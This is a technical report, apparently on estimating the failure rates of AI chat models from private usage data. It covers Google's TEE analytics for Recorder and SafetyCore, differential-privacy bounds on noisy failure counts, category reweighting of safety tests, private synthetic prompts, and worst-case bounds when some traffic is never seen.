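The design still has several weaknesses. An attacker may learn something from side channels, such as the length of the encrypted data, a program's running time or its pattern of memory use. Tandon notes known attacks on current hardware, and the design assumes that the chip manufacturer doesn't collude with Google. Anyone able to submit fake uploads could also distort the counts. Differential privacy would still protect real users, but the resulting failure rate would be wrong.

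### Use in the Recorder app

Google uses the system in Recorder, an app that records and transcribes speech on its Pixel phones. A small model, Gemma 3 4B, sorts transcripts into topics such as reminders and business meetings. The transcripts come only from users who have switched on the "Improve for everyone" setting. Stronger privacy technology could in principle justify including everyone, but here the statistics still leave out people who decline to share.

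Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee as "user-level" with ε = 1. According to Cheu and colleagues, the system treats each upload separately, so a team that wants to protect a user's whole week of data has to schedule uploads accordingly. The two descriptions agree only if each user sends one upload in the period covered. Google planned to let the system regroup uploads by user inside the TEE.

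The same design could measure a failure rate without anyone reading a transcript. Lagzdin and Ramage propose running a grader inside the TEE to judge the summaries that Recorder writes. Scale is an obstacle, because Tandon puts current workloads at up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch, on ordinary processors. If failures were as rare as GPT-5.4's self-harm failures in ChatGPT, a batch that size would contain about four, even before the system added noise. A small model may also be a poor grader, though Google is working on support for faster chips and larger models.

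### Measuring Android's safety classifiers

SafetyCore is an Android service that supports on-device safety features, such as protection from unwanted content. Google promises that the content stays on the device, so its engineers can't look at what the classifiers flag. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (May 2026), Gascón and Raykova announced a system to measure the classifiers' "true positive" rate across many phones.

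The system adds a layer of cryptography because researchers keep finding new side channels in TEEs. Each phone sends one encrypted message, and the server adds the messages together without decrypting them. Small groups of phones hold pieces of information that help decrypt the total, which already has noise added. No server sees an individual phone's value, even inside a TEE. Google will use the system to collect "metadata indicative of the effectiveness" of its tools. Gascón and Raykova report no measured rates and don't explain how a phone could determine whether a classifier was right.

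That question affects the accuracy of the result more than the encryption does. Suppose phones receive a million images, of which 10,000 are unwanted, and a classifier flags 9,000 images, 6,000 of them correctly. Two-thirds of its alerts are right, but it has caught only 60% of the unwanted images. The true-positive rate normally means that 60%, also called sensitivity, and calculating it requires knowing about the 4,000 unwanted images the classifier missed.

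The server receives only totals, so each phone must determine whether the classifier was right before it sends its message. It could use the owner's reaction to a warning, but someone who taps "view anyway" may have seen a false alarm or may just be curious, and reactions can't reveal images the classifier missed. A second, larger classifier could check unflagged images too, but this would measure how often the two classifiers agree, and both may make the same mistakes. Planted test images have known answers, but they reintroduce the difference between tests and real use. The best evidence would come from owners who agree to label a random sample of their own images, both flagged and unflagged. As with chats, though, misses can be rare and volunteers unrepresentative.

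### What a surprising count can't explain

All these systems work best when the developer knows what to count. With labels fixed in advance, they can estimate how much traffic concerns health or coding, or how often a grader finds a listed failure. Razeghi points out that fixed labels also allow comparisons over time, whereas Urania forms new clusters from each dataset, so a cluster in March may have no counterpart in April. Urania and Calliope can find topics that nobody listed, but only common ones.

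Rare labels can go unreported even when they are on the list. In one of Razeghi's experiments, the system published only the ten concepts with the highest noisy totals, and concepts that appeared in few records seldom made the top ten. A developer interested in a rare failure should request its count directly, whatever its rank.

Suppose the noisy count of responses that encourage self-harm rises from 40 one week to 90 the next, far more than the noise can explain. The model may have got worse, or a news story may have prompted more conversations about suicide. The grader may have started to misread a new slang term, or somebody may have sent fake uploads. A developer with ordinary logs would read some of the 90 responses and probably know the cause within an hour. With these systems the developer can't read them, because the guarantee exists to prevent that. It can only test a possible explanation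 by turning it into another question with fixed answers and running a new count, which uses up more of the privacy budget. Under Cheu and colleagues' example policy, each upload can contribute only once, so the new question has to wait for new uploads.

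## How much privacy noise widens a failure-rate bound

A developer that sees only a noisy count of failures can still calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. For a single count at ε = 1, the noise raises the bound by about a fifth. The effect of the noise is far larger when the system protects heavy users, publishes many counts or has to discover new kinds of failure.

### When the published count is zero

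Suppose a grader checks one response in each of n randomly chosen conversations and finds K failures. The system adds Laplace noise to K and publishes the sum. Laplace noise is a continuous version of the whole-number noise in the previous section. It is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average size is 1/ε. This is enough noise for the privacy guarantee because one conversation can change K by at most one.

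If the true failure rate is r, K closely follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = rn. The chance of exactly k failures is then e^(−λ) λ^k / k!. When there are k failures, the published value is at or below zero only if the noise is −k or lower, which has probability ½e^(−εk). Averaging over every possible k gives

P(value ≤ 0) = Σ e^(−λ) (λ^k / k!) · ½e^(−εk)

= ½e^(−λ) Σ (λe^(−ε))^k / k!

= ½ exp(−λ(1 − e^(−ε))).

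The 95% upper bound is the λ at which this probability falls to 0.05. Solving for λ and dividing by n gives the bound on the failure rate after a published value of zero:

upper bound = [ln 10 / (1 − e^(−ε))] / n.

| ε | Average size of the noise | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 3.00/n |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.30/n |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.66/n |
| 1 | 1 | 3.64/n |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5.85/n |
| 0.1 | 10 | 24.2/n |
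| 0.01 | 100 | 231/n |

Without noise, a sample with one failure never gives a count of zero. With noise at ε = 1, it gives a count at or below zero 18% of the time, so such a count is weaker evidence of a low failure rate.

As ε grows, the bound in the table tends to 2.3/n, which is lower than the ordinary rule's 3/n, because Laplace noise can push a true zero below zero. If the noise is tiny and there are no failures, the published value is equally likely to be just below zero or just above it. Values just below zero give bounds of 2.3/n or less, while most of those just above give bounds close to 3/n. The 5% error rate is an average over both cases, so the lower bound does not mean that the noise has added information. When the noise is this small, a developer could round the published value to the nearest whole number and use 3/n.

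Urania uses whole-number noise, which removes this oddity. The factor ½ in the derivation becomes 1/(1 + e^(−ε)). The bound after a reported count of zero is then 4.24/n at ε = 1 and approaches 3/n as ε grows.

### Other published values

For a published value z, the same derivation gives

upper bound = [(ln 10 + εz) / (1 − e^(−ε))] / n.

This is exact when z is zero or negative, but a developer shouldn't apply it directly to negative values. At ε = 1, a z of −2 would give a bound of 0.48/n and a z of −3 a bound below zero, only because the noise happened to be large. It's safer to treat every negative value as zero, which gives a bound that holds at least 95% of the time.

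Some systems replace negative values with zero before they publish. The bound of 3.64/n still holds, because the derivation covers every value at or below zero. But the replacement biases totals upward. At ε = 0.1, a true count of zero becomes 5 on average, so the published counts for twelve failure-free months would add up to about 60. Kao and Reiter (2025), in *Interval Estimation for Binomial Proportions Under Differential Privacy*, note that the US Census Bureau publishes its noisy 2020 counts without replacing negative values, which keeps estimates unbiased.

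For positive values, the formula gives a bound that is slightly too high and therefore safe. The table shows the exact bounds, which a computer can find by trying values of λ.

| Published value | No noise | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 3.64/n | 24.2/n |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 5.13/n | 25.2/n |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10.6/n | 29.5/n |

At ε = 1, the noise barely affects the bound once there are a few failures, because chance variation in the sample is already larger than the noise. At ε = 0.1, the noise dominates, and a published count of 5 failures is hardly different from a published count of 0.

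### Which interval methods can be trusted

A developer might prefer a standard statistical formula to this calculation. Kao and Reiter tested several ways of turning a noisy proportion into a 95% interval. They ran 5,000 simulations in each setting and recorded the coverage, which is how often the interval contained the true proportion. Two methods add the variance of the noise to the textbook Wald and Wilson formulas. Two are Bayesian and start from different assumptions about the proportion. The "exact" method simulates the sampling and the noise for many candidate proportions and keeps those that could plausibly have produced the published value.

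The table gives the lowest coverage for samples of 100 with Laplace noise and ε between 0.1 and 5.

| Method | Any proportion tested | True proportion of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wald with added variance | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Wilson with added variance | 93.9% | 94.7% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| Exact | 94.9% | 95.3% |

The exact method kept its stated coverage, within simulation error, and the Bayesian method with a uniform prior nearly did. The Wald formula had the worst coverage, which was lowest at the smallest proportion. A sixth method, which first draws plausible values of the true count, gave wider intervals than necessary. Kao and Reiter prefer the Bayesian intervals, partly because they are narrower when the noise is strong. For a safety bound, the exact method seems better, because an interval that is too wide does less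 harm than one that misses the true rate.

None of these simulations tested proportions as low as the failure rates that matter for safety. The smallest was 10%, about 2,700 times GPT-5.4's self-harm rate in ChatGPT. The number of failures matters more than the rate, but the smallest average count was still 10. The results therefore offer some guidance to a developer who found dozens of failures in a large sample, but not to a developer who found no failures.

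The Wald formula fails badly when the count is zero. Its one-sided 95% bound is then 2.33/(εn). At ε = 1 this is 2.33/n, but the correct bound is 3.64/n. At ε = 10 the formula gives 0.23/n. If the true rate were 1/n, about 37% of samples would contain no failures, and in most of those samples the ε = 10 bound would be below the true rate.

A developer that can choose the noise can do better with the method in *Differentially Private Inference for Binomial Data* (Awan and Slavković, 2019), which gives an exact upper bound for any published value, including zero. The method uses whole-number noise plus a random fraction between −½ and ½. Awan and Slavković prove that no other differentially private method is better at excluding rates above the true one.

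### Heavy users and repeated releases

The noise used for the 3.64/n bound protects one conversation in one count. To protect a user who may contribute 50 conversations, the system must hide a change of up to 50 in the count, so the noise must be 50 times larger. Replacing ε with ε/50 in the formula raises the bound to 116/n at ε = 1.

One user's failures also tend to cluster, which the Poisson model doesn't account for. If each affected user met ten failures, a clean sample without noise would give a bound of 30/n, because it would contain a tenth as many independent chances to find a problem. With noise for 50 conversations, clustering raises the bound only from 116/n to 127/n.

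Publishing more counts has a similar effect. Suppose a developer replays the same n conversations each month with its latest model and publishes counts for 20 kinds of failure. Each conversation could affect all 20 counts in all 12 months. If a total ε of 1 for the year is split equally among these 240 counts, each gets an ε of 1/240, and a published zero gives a bound of about 554/n.

A developer can avoid much of this widening when the counts come from separate data. This is parallel composition, the rule that let Urania use its keyword budget only once across all its clusters. If the developer uses new conversations each month and protects single conversations, the months no longer share a budget. The budget is then shared only among the 20 kinds of failure, and the bound falls to 47/n. If the 20 categories were topics, with each conversation in exactly one, the full ε = 1 would be available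 for every topic. The bound would then be 3.64/n, where n is the number of conversations on that topic. For a topic with 2% of a million conversations, the bound would be 0.018%.

The bound also depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined and on whether the guarantee protects a conversation or a user. Adding or removing a conversation changes one topic's count, but replacing it with another can change two. In *Differentially private ratio statistics*, Shoham and Ligett (2025) split ε between two counts to cover a person who moves from one to the other. Halving the budget this way gives a bound of 5.85/n. Someone who comes back every month appears in every month's data, so new conversations don't renew the privacy budget if the guarantee covers the whole user. A user who has fifty conversations a month has 600 in a year, and a total ε of 1 then gives a bound of about 1,383/n. The developer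 could instead promise ε = 1 per month and return to 116/n, but the guarantee for the user's whole year would weaken to ε = 12.

Overlapping counts can also need less noise than the full split requires. Liu and colleagues set the noise by how many labels one conversation may receive, regardless of how many labels are on the list. If the grader in the replay example could report at most two kinds of failure per response, each conversation would affect at most 24 counts in a year, and the bound would fall from 554/n to 56/n. But the system would miss any third kind of failure in the same response.

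Adding up the ε values is also a pessimistic way to account for many releases. *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (Harrison and Manurangsi, 2026) uses a variant of the definition that gives a tighter total. This variant suits Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, which needs a small δ. For 240 counts, Gaussian noise has to grow by a factor of √240, or about 15, while Laplace noise grows by a factor of 240. With ε = 1 and δ at one in a million for the whole year, Gaussian noise gives a bound of about 110/n. For a single count, though, it gives roughly 8/n, more than twice the Laplace figure.

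### One million conversations or 100 million

The noise added to a count doesn't grow with the number of conversations, so it matters less in a larger sample. The table shows the bounds, in failures per million responses, when the published count is zero, using Laplace noise and a total ε of 1.

| What the system protects and publishes | Bound | n = 1 million | n = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
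| No noise | 3.00/n | 3.0 | 0.030 |
| One conversation, one count | 3.64/n | 3.6 | 0.036 |
| One conversation, 20 overlapping counts | 47/n | 47 | 0.47 |
| A user with 50 conversations, one count | 116/n | 116 | 1.2 |
| One conversation, 240 overlapping counts | 554/n | 554 | 5.5 |

GPT-5.4's self-harm failures occurred 37 times per million responses. With a million conversations, only the first two settings could show that a new model's rate was lower, but all five could with 100 million. For a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations (0.1 per million), even 100 million are enough only in the first two settings.

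The same pattern appears when there are failures to count. At a rate of 37 self-harm failures per million conversations, the noise that protects a user with 50 conversations typically moves the count for one million conversations by about 70, which makes the published value almost useless. For 100 million conversations, the count is about 3,700, and the same noise changes it by about 2%.

A grader also has to process all those conversations. Google's system currently handles up to about 100,000 inputs per batch, so 100 million would take 1,000 batches. If the system added noise to each batch separately, the noise in the total would typically be about 45 at ε = 1. To get the figures in the table, the system has to combine the batches before adding noise.

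Comparing two models requires more failures than bounding the rate of one. In *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio*, Shoham and Ligett (2026) added privacy noise at ε = 0.5 to the results of old medical trials. In an aspirin trial with 104 heart attacks in one group and 189 in the other, the noise widened the interval for the ratio of the two risks by only 13%. In a tuberculosis trial where one group had four deaths, it raised the average width of the interval for the odds ratio from 14 to about 62,000. That interval was already very wide, and they argue that privacy noise does the most harm where there was too little data to begin with. Their formulas also replace any count below one with one, so they can't be used to compare two models when one has no recorded failures.

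### Failures that nobody has named

All these bounds assume that the kind of failure was on a list before anyone looked at the data. The system then publishes a value for it even when the true count is zero, and the developer computes the bound from that value. If the labels come from the conversations instead, the system doesn't guarantee a value for each one, so a failure missing from the output may have occurred many times or never.

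Such labels need the publication threshold described in the previous section, a method that Harrison and Manurangsi trace to work on search logs.

The threshold, T, depends on δ. Noise can lift a label found in just one conversation over the threshold, and the chance of that must be no more than δ:

½e^(−ε(T − 1)) = δ, so T = 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε.

With ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the threshold T is about 14. A lower threshold leaks more often. In an example on the blog "Ted is writing things", with a threshold of 5 and ε of about 1.1, a category with one member would appear 0.6% of the time. The threshold of 14 assumes one label per conversation. In the previous section's example, which allowed up to five labels, the threshold was 66.

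*Differentially private partition selection* (Desfontaines, Voss and colleagues, 2022) derives the highest possible chance of publishing a label under the same guarantee, again with one label per person. The table compares that chance with the simple rule's.

| Conversations with the label | Chance of publication, simple rule | Best possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005% | 0.009% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 1.3% |
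| 12 | 6% | 9% |
| 14 | 44% | 70% |
| 17 | 97% | 99% |

Even the best rule almost always hides a failure that occurred ten times. With δ = 0, no rule can publish any label it finds in the data. Harrison and Manurangsi also show that publishing the count along with the label has a drawback, because methods that only add noise to the count can't reach the best possible chance of publishing the label.

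Under the simple rule's threshold, an unnamed kind of failure with an expected count of 22 still has a 5% chance of staying hidden. If a label doesn't appear, the developer can therefore claim only that its rate is below about 22/n, which is six times the 3.64/n bound for a failure on the list. Finding unknown failures takes many examples even without privacy noise. The audit by Williams and colleagues, which worked on readable chats, needed about 20 expected examples, though it allowed only a 0.5% chance of missing each kind.

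The 22/n figure also holds only if the model gives the same failure the same label every time. If 30 conversations show one new failure and the model gives it three different labels, ten times each, the simple rule has about a 2% chance of publishing any of them.

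## Reweighting safety tests with private usage statistics

To count failures in private traffic, a developer needs a grader that can read it. Counts of topics need less access, and companies already publish some of them. Category reweighting combines those counts with the failure rates from the developer's own test:

estimate = Σ q_c (k_c / n_c),

where q_c is the category share, n_c the number of test prompts in the category and k_c the number of failures among them. Gans recommends the same correction for benchmark scores in general, with shares taken from usage logs or product telemetry.

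Suppose the developer of the invented model in the first section runs its test once, with 10,000 prompts.

| Category | Share of traffic | Test prompts | Failures | Contribution to estimate | 95% upper bound on contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60% | 2,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.090% |
| General advice | 38% | 3,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.038% |
| Mental-health crisis | 2% | 5,000 | 20 | 0.008% | 0.012% |

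The unweighted result is 0.2% and the reweighted estimate is 0.008%. The model's true failure rate is 0.0216%, so the unweighted result is about nine times the true rate and the reweighted estimate is less than half of it. An underestimate like this doesn't require an unusual sample, because at the true rates a test of this size finds no failures in either coding or general advice about 45% of the time.

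By the 3/n rule, zero failures in 2,000 coding prompts is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.15%. The testers learned least about coding, which makes up 60% of traffic. Coding could therefore add up to 0.09 percentage points to the overall failure rate, eleven times the estimate for all categories combined.

Adding up the last column would overstate the total because it assumes the worst case in every category at once. Allowing a 4% chance of error for the two clean categories together and 1% for crisis conversations is a safe alternative, and gives an upper bound of about 0.11% for all traffic. A random sample of 10,000 real responses with two failures, roughly the expected number, would give an upper bound of 0.063%.

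The developer needs about 18,000 coding prompts without a failure to bring coding's possible contribution below 0.01%, because 0.6 × 3/n must be less than 0.0001. Running that many prompts may still not be enough, because the model's true failure rate on coding prompts is 0.01%. At that rate, 18,000 prompts would produce 1.8 failures on average, and none only 17% of the time.

The shares must also use the same unit as the failure rate. Clio measures shares of conversations, but a failure rate is measured per response. If crisis conversations contained three times as many responses as others, 2% of conversations would be 5.8% of responses, and the true failure rate would be 0.036%. This mismatch matters far more than privacy noise, which at ε = 1 typically changes a category's count by about one.

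### Where to spend the test prompts

The variance of the reweighted estimate is

Σ q_c² f_c (1 − f_c) / n_c,

where f_c is the true failure rate in the category. Its square root is the typical error. At the example's true rates this is 0.0167 percentage points, nearly as large as the failure rate itself. Crisis conversations take up half the test but account for only 1% of the variance, while coding accounts for 64%.

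The developer doesn't know the true failure rates, and using the measured ones is dangerous because a category with no observed failures then adds nothing to the variance. The typical error appears to be 0.0018 percentage points, and the resulting 95% range of 0.0045% to 0.0115% excludes the true rate.

For a fixed number of prompts, the variance is lowest when n_c is proportional to q_c √(f_c (1 − f_c)). This is called Neyman allocation, after a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. It assigns more prompts to common categories and to categories where results vary more from prompt to prompt. When failures are rare, results vary most in the categories with the highest failure rates.

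| How to divide 10,000 prompts | Coding | General advice | Crisis | Typical error | Most that a category without failures could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 0.0167 points | 0.090% |
| In proportion to traffic | 6,000 | 3,800 | 200 | 0.0147 points | 0.030% |
| Neyman allocation | 4,750 | 4,250 | 1,000 | 0.0126 points | 0.038% |

The best way to divide tests among categories depends on what the developer wants to claim. Neyman allocation gives the most accurate estimate. When no category has any failures, the upper bound is 3 times the largest q_c/n_c. Dividing the tests in proportion to traffic minimizes this bound by making the ratio equal in every category, which gives the familiar 3/n.

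Neyman allocation also needs the failure rates that the test is supposed to measure. A developer could estimate them from a small pilot, but a pilot of 100 coding prompts would almost certainly find no failures, and the formula would then give coding no more prompts. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) found in *TS-Neyman* that rules which trust such early estimates can do more than ten times worse after a sparse pilot. Their method repeatedly draws a plausible spread for each category and sends the next prompt to the category where it would reduce the variance most, so a barely tested category keeps getting prompts. On real online comments, it reduced the mean squared error by roughly 7% to 14% compared with testing every category equally.

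That gain is modest, and in a category with no failures so far the draws depend heavily on the developer's starting guess, which might reasonably come from an earlier model's failure rates. Morikawa and colleagues also adjust for cost by dividing each category's allocation by the square root of its price per prompt. If a clinician has to grade crisis responses at nine times the usual cost, that category's allocation relative to the others falls to a third of what it would otherwise be.

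### When prompts within a category differ

Reweighting treats all prompts in a category as interchangeable. Suppose the example's coding traffic consists of simple questions (50% of all traffic), which fail 0.002% of the time, and tasks in which the model uses tools (10%), which fail 0.05% of the time. The average failure rate for coding is still 0.01%. If the test's coding prompts are all simple questions, the reweighted estimate settles at 0.0168%, about a fifth too low, however many such prompts the developer adds. The shares for coding, advice and crisis are all correct, but the estimate is still wrong because they don't distinguish tool use from simple questions.

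Difficulty is a harder problem, because test writers often choose prompts on which earlier models failed. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, explain when such choices matter through the example of a program that estimates tumour size from a scan. If researchers discard scans based on how the scans look, the relation between scan and tumour size stays the same, and weighting can correct the mix. If they tend to leave out patients who received a low dose of contrast agent, the relation changes, because the dose affects how a tumour of a given size appears. Choosing prompts for their difficulty similarly changes the relation between a topic and its failure rate.

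Test prompts may also differ from real ones in style. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) reports that a simple classifier judged only 14.8% of the original benchmark prompts to resemble real use rather than tests. Targeted rewriting raised this to 26.4%, so most prompts still looked like tests.

A developer can correct for difficulty if it can measure it in both the test and the private traffic. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), rewriting benchmark questions in different styles lost more of the hard questions than the easy ones. To correct for this, the researchers scored each original question by how well several models answered it, sorted the questions into ten groups and restored each group to its original weight. Measuring difficulty this way in private traffic requires replay, which means running models on users' prompts. A private counting system can more easily record length,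 the number of earlier turns or the use of tools.

### How fine the categories can be

Splitting coding into simple questions and tool tasks removes that error, provided the test covers both. A developer might want to split every topic by language, length and tool use, but the counts soon become too small to publish. For example, a sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 5,000 crisis conversations. If these were divided evenly among ten languages and two lengths, each of the twenty groups would contain 250 conversations, too few to publish under a minimum group size of 500.

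Merging small groups can distort the mix too. Wei, Ramamurthy and Varshney (2017), in *Distribution-Preserving k-Anonymity*, studied k-anonymity, which requires each record to be indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. The usual method is to cluster similar records and publish a typical value for each cluster. With many clusters, those values spread out too evenly, so a region with eight times as many records as another gets only about twice as many clusters. A developer who treated the published values as a sample of traffic would give rare uses too much weight. Publishing each cluster's size would mostly avoid this, while the researchers instead transform the values to restore the original distribution.

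Finer categories also leave fewer test prompts in each category. If the developer spread 10,000 prompts evenly over 120 categories, each would get about 83. A category with 10% of traffic and no failures in testing could then contribute up to 0.36% to the overall failure rate, four times the coding bound in the original example. Dividing the prompts in proportion to traffic would keep the overall bound at 3/n, but a category with 0.01% of traffic would get only one prompt.

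### A category missing from the test

If the developer learns from published shares that tool tasks make up 10% of traffic, but its test contains none, it has no failure rate to multiply by 10%. Dropping the category and scaling the others up to 100% gives an estimate of 0.0184%, but if tool tasks failed 1% of the time, the true overall rate would be 0.117%. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart-failure study that includes only men, where no weighting can show what the results would be for women.

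Ten tool tasks among the 10,000 prompts would hardly be better. Each would have a weight of 100, so a single failure would add one percentage point to the estimate. Even with no failures, the category could still contribute up to 2.6%. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) caps extreme weights at a limit that depends on the sample size. A cap makes the estimate steadier but introduces bias. In this example, a cap of 10 would treat tool tasks as 1% of traffic instead of 10%.

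The only real solution is to test the missing category. The developer can tell from the shares that it needs prompts about tool use, but not what users' requests look like.

### Artificial prompts that imitate private ones

Differentially private synthetic text could fill that gap. A language model writes artificial messages that resemble a private collection overall, and staff can then read, label and reuse them without further privacy loss. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu et al., 2025), a survey led by Google researchers, lists model evaluation as a possible use, but warns that a synthetic dataset that scores well on general measures may still be unfit for a particular purpose.

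In 2025 Apple described a way to make such messages without collecting any users' emails.

1. A language model writes many messages on varied topics, such as an invitation to play tennis, without access to real emails.
2. Apple turns each message into an embedding and sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners share analytics data.
3. Each device compares them with a few of the owner's recent emails and picks the closest.
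4. Devices report their choices under differential privacy, so Apple learns which messages are most popular overall but not what any one device chose.
5. Apple uses the popular messages as training or test data, or writes variations on them, such as replacing tennis with football, for another round.

Apple aims to improve features such as email summaries. For estimating failure rates, its method has the drawback that a device can only choose among the messages it receives. If none of them resembles an email from someone in crisis, the device will pick the nearest alternative, perhaps a message about feeling tired. Rare messages are also hard to detect. In Apple's related system for short image prompts, hundreds of people have to use the same term before Apple can discover it, and the email method uses the same systems to set its noise. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from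 Embeddings* (2026) similarly notes that each round needs enough participants to offset the noise.

A company that already holds the prompts can train a generator on them. In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Kairouz and colleagues trained a language model with differential privacy on 180,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, then used it to generate a million new ones. They sorted the new prompts into 1,000 clusters and counted how many real prompts were closest to each cluster. They then added noise to the counts and selected synthetic prompts in the resulting proportions. This selection is a form of category reweighting done before testing.

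The researchers used MAUVE to measure how similar the synthetic prompts were to real ones, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match. The scores depend on a scaling choice, so their ranking matters more than their exact values.

| Prompts compared with real ones | MAUVE score |
|---|---|
| FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 0.124 |
| Synthetic, ε = 2.86, before selection | 0.893 |
| Synthetic, ε = 2.91, after selection | 0.967 |
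| Synthetic, ε = 5.94, before selection | 0.912 |
| Synthetic, ε = 5.98, after selection | 0.975 |
| Synthetic, no privacy, after selection | 0.999 |

Selection improved the match and used little of the privacy budget. But the score probably overstates the improvement, because the selection step and MAUVE both group prompts by the same kind of embedding. A version of the score based on word frequencies showed a smaller improvement at the stricter privacy setting, from 0.932 to 0.958. Yu and colleagues also varied the number of clusters. More clusters helped at first, but beyond a certain point the match stopped improving or got worse, probably because each count became too small relative to the noise.

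The synthetic prompts worked well for training. A model trained on the ε = 5.98 set won 67.8% of comparisons with a common baseline, while one trained on real prompts won 68.9%. But training can succeed without the rare prompts that largely determine a safety failure rate.

### Whether rare and dangerous prompts survive

In the selection step, a kind of prompt that makes up 0.005% of traffic would have nine real examples among the 180,000. The noise typically shifts each count up or down by ten. If all nine examples fell in one cluster, the noise would have about an 18% chance of removing the cluster and the same chance of more than doubling its share.

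The generator may already have lost such prompts. *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy* (2022) warns that strong privacy makes rare patterns unlikely to appear in the output and that this affects small classes most. Under the privacy guarantee, one person's prompt can barely influence the generator, so the generator will seldom imitate an unusual prompt. Yu and colleagues planted fake phone numbers and addresses in the training data, some of them 100 times, and the private generators never reproduced one. That is good evidence for privacy, but it concerns exact strings and doesn't show how well the generators preserve whole subjects.

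The experiment can't show whether dangerous prompts survive, because the researchers first removed every conversation that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. They also removed conversations that contained a redacted name, and together these exclusions reduced the data from about 780,000 prompts to 500,000. They kept only English prompts and only the first message of each conversation, so the results don't cover a user who becomes distressed over many messages. One of the training settings also made the generator favour short prompts.

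Later methods can imitate whole conversations, with mixed results. *DP-RFT* (2026) uses WildChat to compare a method of the same name with an older one, Aug-PE, which improves candidate texts through rounds of private voting. DP-RFT's wording was closer to real chats, and its message lengths matched better overall, but Aug-PE better reproduced the contrast between short user messages and long replies. These comparisons don't measure whether the synthetic chats would cause a model to fail as often as real ones.

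A business customer may want protection for its whole organisation, not just for single prompts. Ponomareva and colleagues note that the best training methods typically need at least tens of thousands of protected units. If each unit is an organisation such as a hospital, a chatbot company would struggle to find that many, though it can easily find that many individual users.

No published study appears to have used private synthetic prompts to estimate a safety failure rate. OpenAI could test the idea much as it tested WildChat. It would make a synthetic set from logs it is allowed to replay, run the same model on both, and compare the rates for each kind of failure. The comparison would have to include flagged prompts and long conversations. If the generator lost the example's crisis conversations, the measured rate would fall by more than a third, but a similarity score for the whole set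 might barely change.

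## Bounding the failure rate when some traffic is never seen

Replay, usage summaries and private counts all need some access to the traffic. When a hospital uses a model under zero data retention (ZDR), the developer may have no text, labels or counts from the hospital's traffic. The developer can still calculate the highest overall failure rate consistent with its data, but the result depends heavily on what the developer assumes about the traffic it can't see.

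Let u be the hidden share, the fraction of deployment traffic that the developer cannot examine at all. The overall failure rate is

r = (1 − u) r_visible + u r_hidden.

Suppose the unseen share of traffic, u, is 30% and the visible traffic has a failure rate of 0.02%. The visible traffic contributes 0.7 × 0.02% = 0.014% to the overall failure rate, r. The hidden traffic adds nothing if the model never fails there and 30 percentage points if it always does. Without further assumptions, r could be anywhere from 0.014% to about 30%.

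Nobody expects a model to fail on every hidden request. But visible logs can't exclude it, because they contain no information about hidden requests.

### Worst-case bounds and partial identification

This reasoning comes from the economist Charles Manski's work on partial identification, the study of what can be learned when data narrow a quantity only to a range. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which persist however large it gets. Missing outcomes are a simple example, because a larger sample also contains more of them. For a proportion such as a failure rate, the worst-case range is as wide as the share of outcomes that are missing, here 30 percentage points.

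In 1954 Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed similarly cautious bounds to account for people who don't answer surveys, but Cochran later decided that the resulting errors were too large to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect often can't show whether the treatment helps or harms, and an upper bound of 30% on a safety failure rate is no more useful.

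Manski, who began the formal analysis in 1989, treats the worst case as a starting point. Researchers can then add assumptions and see how much each one narrows the range. But conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes his approach as a rejection of the "all or nothing" view, in which researchers either learn a quantity exactly or learn nothing about it.

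A common strong assumption is that data are missing at random. Here it would mean that hidden traffic has the same failure rate as visible traffic, so r would be exactly 0.02%. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. It is especially doubtful for ZDR traffic, since customers ask for ZDR because of what they send.

A weaker assumption is that two groups have the same failure rate but different hidden shares. OpenAI's storage rules may create such groups, since API customers who want their data stored outside the United States need a special retention arrangement. Suppose 90% of European hospitals' traffic is hidden, compared with 20% of American hospitals' traffic, and the model fails equally often for both. The worst-case failure rate for the American hospitals, about 20%, then applies to the European ones too. This is much lower than 90% but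 still far too high for a safety claim, and a difference in language could make the assumption false.

### Limiting how much worse hidden traffic can be

A more useful assumption is that hidden traffic fails at most Γ (gamma) times as often as visible traffic. The overall rate then satisfies

r ≤ r_visible × (1 − u + uΓ).

With u = 30%, r_visible = 0.02% and Γ = 10, the upper bound is 0.02% × 3.7 = 0.074%. The developer can also calculate how large Γ can be before a claim fails. To claim that r is below 0.1%, the developer needs 0.7 + 0.3Γ to be less than 5, so Γ must be below about 14.

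This calculation treats the visible rate as known exactly. In practice, the developer must use the 95% upper bound from its sample, which lowers the largest Γ it can allow.

| Visible responses examined | Failures found | Upper bound on visible rate | Largest Γ that keeps r below 0.1% | Upper bound on r with no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.063% | 3.0 | 30.04% |
| 100,000 | 20 | 0.029% | 9.1 | 30.02% |
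| 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.022% | 12.5 | 30.02% |
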